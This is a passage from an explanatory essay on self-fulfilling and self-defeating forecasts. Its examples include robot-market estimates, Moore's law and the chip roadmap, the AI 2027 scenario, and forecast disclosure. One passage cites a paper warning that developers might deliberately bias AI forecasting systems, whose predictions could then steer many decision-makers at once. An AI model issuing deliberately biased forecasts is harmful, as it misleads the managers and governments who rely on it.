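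A central bank controls the interest rate that its forecast depends on, but a consultancy does not control whether makers build robot factories. If they build none, nobody finds out whether $850 million was right. Makers are also most likely to build when orders are already strong, so a forecast could be right for the years in which they build but still mislead a government about what a subsidised factory would achieve. AI may not make such forecasts easier. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

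The chip industry went further and turned a forecast into a shared plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, a trend now called Moore's law. Each new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing machines at the same time, and different companies make most of them. A lens maker that is ready two years early has no buyers, and one that is two years late delays everyone else. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, published a roadmap with Moore's law as its baseline, which let firms, investors and governments plan for the same dates. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knows that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep pace.

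Companies clearly used this forecast and spent money because of it. It is harder to say how much slower progress would have been without it, because chips had followed the curve for almost 30 years before the 1994 roadmap. Chipmakers and their suppliers had to carry out the plan themselves, and they could check each step against what their machines could do. By contrast, a software company could not tell from Gartner's $7.29 trillion forecast for online trade what it needed to have ready, or by when.

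### What would have happened anyway

A forecaster can also publish, next to the main estimate, an estimate of what would happen without a forecast, for example: "We expect sales of $700 million, of which about $100 million depends on people believing forecasts like this one." *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the 2020 framework omits this comparison because it always assumes some prediction is in use. The 2024 paper uses the outcome with no prediction as its baseline.

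The easiest number in the formula to find is e₀, because before publishing, the forecaster can ask buyers and makers what they expect. Orders already placed and the savings from robots help to estimate y₀. To estimate b, a research firm that covers 200 small markets could withhold a random half of its forecasts for a year, lodge them with an auditor and then compare the two halves. If outcomes are closer to the published forecasts than to the withheld ones, publication has probably moved the markets.

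Readers also need to know who paid for a forecast and who gains from it. Since the dotcom crash, American rules have made sell-side analysts disclose whether their bank does business with the companies they cover, but these rules don't apply to consultancies' market forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe a disclosure that came too late. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed found out only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. The RAND team disclosed, unusually, that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had written most of its first draft.

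Other people can check predictions that are specific and dated. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Nardo (2026) reports in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical predictions mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, while its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not. A forecast that AI will add trillions of dollars is too vague to allow that comparison.

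However, a good score does not always show foresight. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made the same choice five times and, after each round, saw what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. The AI's way of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their behaviour. Anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the AI was improving. This is another reason to hold some forecasts back, because a forecast that nobody has read cannot influence the outcome.

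Outsiders should also test the assumptions that matter most. Gartner's forecast of online trade depended on a guess that 7 per cent of the world's sales would move online. Readers would have trusted the forecast less if they had also seen the total calculated with 3 per cent. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test the core assumptions of influential AI models, and report that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the models' results.

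Their own assessment makes an assumption of this kind. They rate investment in AI as one of the most reliable signals of where the technology is heading, because investors are risking their own money. But they also write that optimistic forecasts attract funding, so a forecaster who raises an estimate because investment has risen is partly responding to earlier forecasts. Orders from customers who pay out of their own profits would be a safer signal.

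### AI forecasters on their own influence

Kokotajlo also led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes far more capable than people within a few years. In a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, the team wrote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping for a self-fulfilling effect. They said they "emphatically are not doing this" because they hoped the events would not happen. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo calls the scenario one possible future, and it has an alternative ending in which governments intervene. Some critics still fear that such dramatic timelines encourage fatalism.

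The *AI 2027* team cannot control how people respond to its scenario. An investor can read it as a promise, a minister as a reason to race China, and a regulator as a reason to slow the companies down. Sarma and colleagues accept that optimistic forecasts may speed up AI by attracting money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may slow it. For *AI 2027*, nobody knows whether b is positive or negative.

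Warnings that come with advice are easier to interpret. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay that called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". If governments followed the advice and superintelligence arrived later as a result, the forecast behind the essay would look wrong because governments had acted on it, just as a warning of a grain shortage looks wrong once farmers have planted more.

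*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, suggests avoiding this by wording forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ...". The platform would also show several scenarios side by side. The proposal describes how a gloomy forecast could fulfil itself if people who trust it panic, grab resources or decide that effort is pointless. The conditional wording helps here too, because it reminds readers that they can still act.

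AI systems that make forecasts raise the same problem on a larger scale. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that expert forecasting could become self-fulfilling if decision-makers and markets act on it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) expected AI forecasts to gain influence as they approached the accuracy of the best humans, and warned that developers might deliberately bias them. According to Alexander, they have now reached that accuracy. If thousands of managers ask the same few models how many competitors will buy robots, they will get similar answers and know that the others have seen them too. Reaction strength would then probably be higher than when each manager read a different consultancy's forecast.

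### Unknown reactions, abuse and attention

Nobody has measured b for a consultancy's forecast, and a bad guess can make the forecast less accurate. Suppose a forecaster assumes b is 0.5 when it is really 0.2. Publishing the corrected forecast of 700 leads to sales of 640, an error of 60, whereas the uncorrected 600 would have led to sales of 620, an error of 20. If b really is 0.5, publishing 600 leads to sales of 650, an error of 50. Correcting too much can therefore produce about as large an error as not correcting at all. The Italian experiment on robots, combined with a guess at how far managers trust forecasts, implied a b of about 0.14. That would raise the self-consistent forecast only from 600 to 616, a change smaller than most forecasters' ordinary error.

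A forecaster can at least judge whether b is likely to be large. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, argues that the effect is strongest when the people who see a forecast also decide the outcome, as traders do in financial markets. It also argues that a forecast can be self-defeating when it leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home or the other side to work harder. The reaction can also change sign over time. In the IMF study, optimistic forecasts were associated with faster growth for about two years and slower growth later. Where the sign is unclear, the honest course is to publish the no-forecast estimate with a range for how much belief might raise or lower it.

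Keeping the two apart also makes corrections harder to abuse. A consultancy that wanted to publish 1,000 could defend it by claiming that b is 0.8, and nobody could prove otherwise. If it had to say that only 600 of the 1,000 would happen without the forecast, investors would see how much of the total depended on other investors.

Palacio-Vera describes a worse abuse, in which a forecaster issues a false public forecast and a correct private one. In his example, the forecaster announces that seven-eighths of a group will cooperate, but knows that the true share will be half that and so privately expects seven-sixteenths. A consultancy that knew b to be 0.5 could likewise tell newspapers that robot sales would reach $1,000 million and tell a paying client $850 million. The client could then plan its factory for the real market while its rivals built too much. A rule that paying clients and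 the public must get the same forecast would prevent this if it were enforced.

Cautious forecasts may also get less notice. Market researchers said in 2000 that big numbers got headlines, and Odlyzko's accurate estimates of Internet traffic did not displace the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days. The most prominent forecast matters even to forecasters who disagree with it. If everyone believes a rival's figure of 1,000, sales will be 850, and a careful forecaster who publishes 600 will look wrong for a year. The forecaster could publish both 600 and 850 and explain that the extra 250 comes from firms buying because of the rival's forecast. That would warn robot makers not to base the size of their next factory on this year's orders.

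Forecasters can also give buyers practical information that a market total leaves out. A retailer deciding whether to buy a $100,000 robot needs to know how many hours of work it will save, how often it breaks down and whether anyone nearby can repair it. The answers depend little on what the whole market will be worth in 2030, and the retailer can check them within a year of buying one robot.
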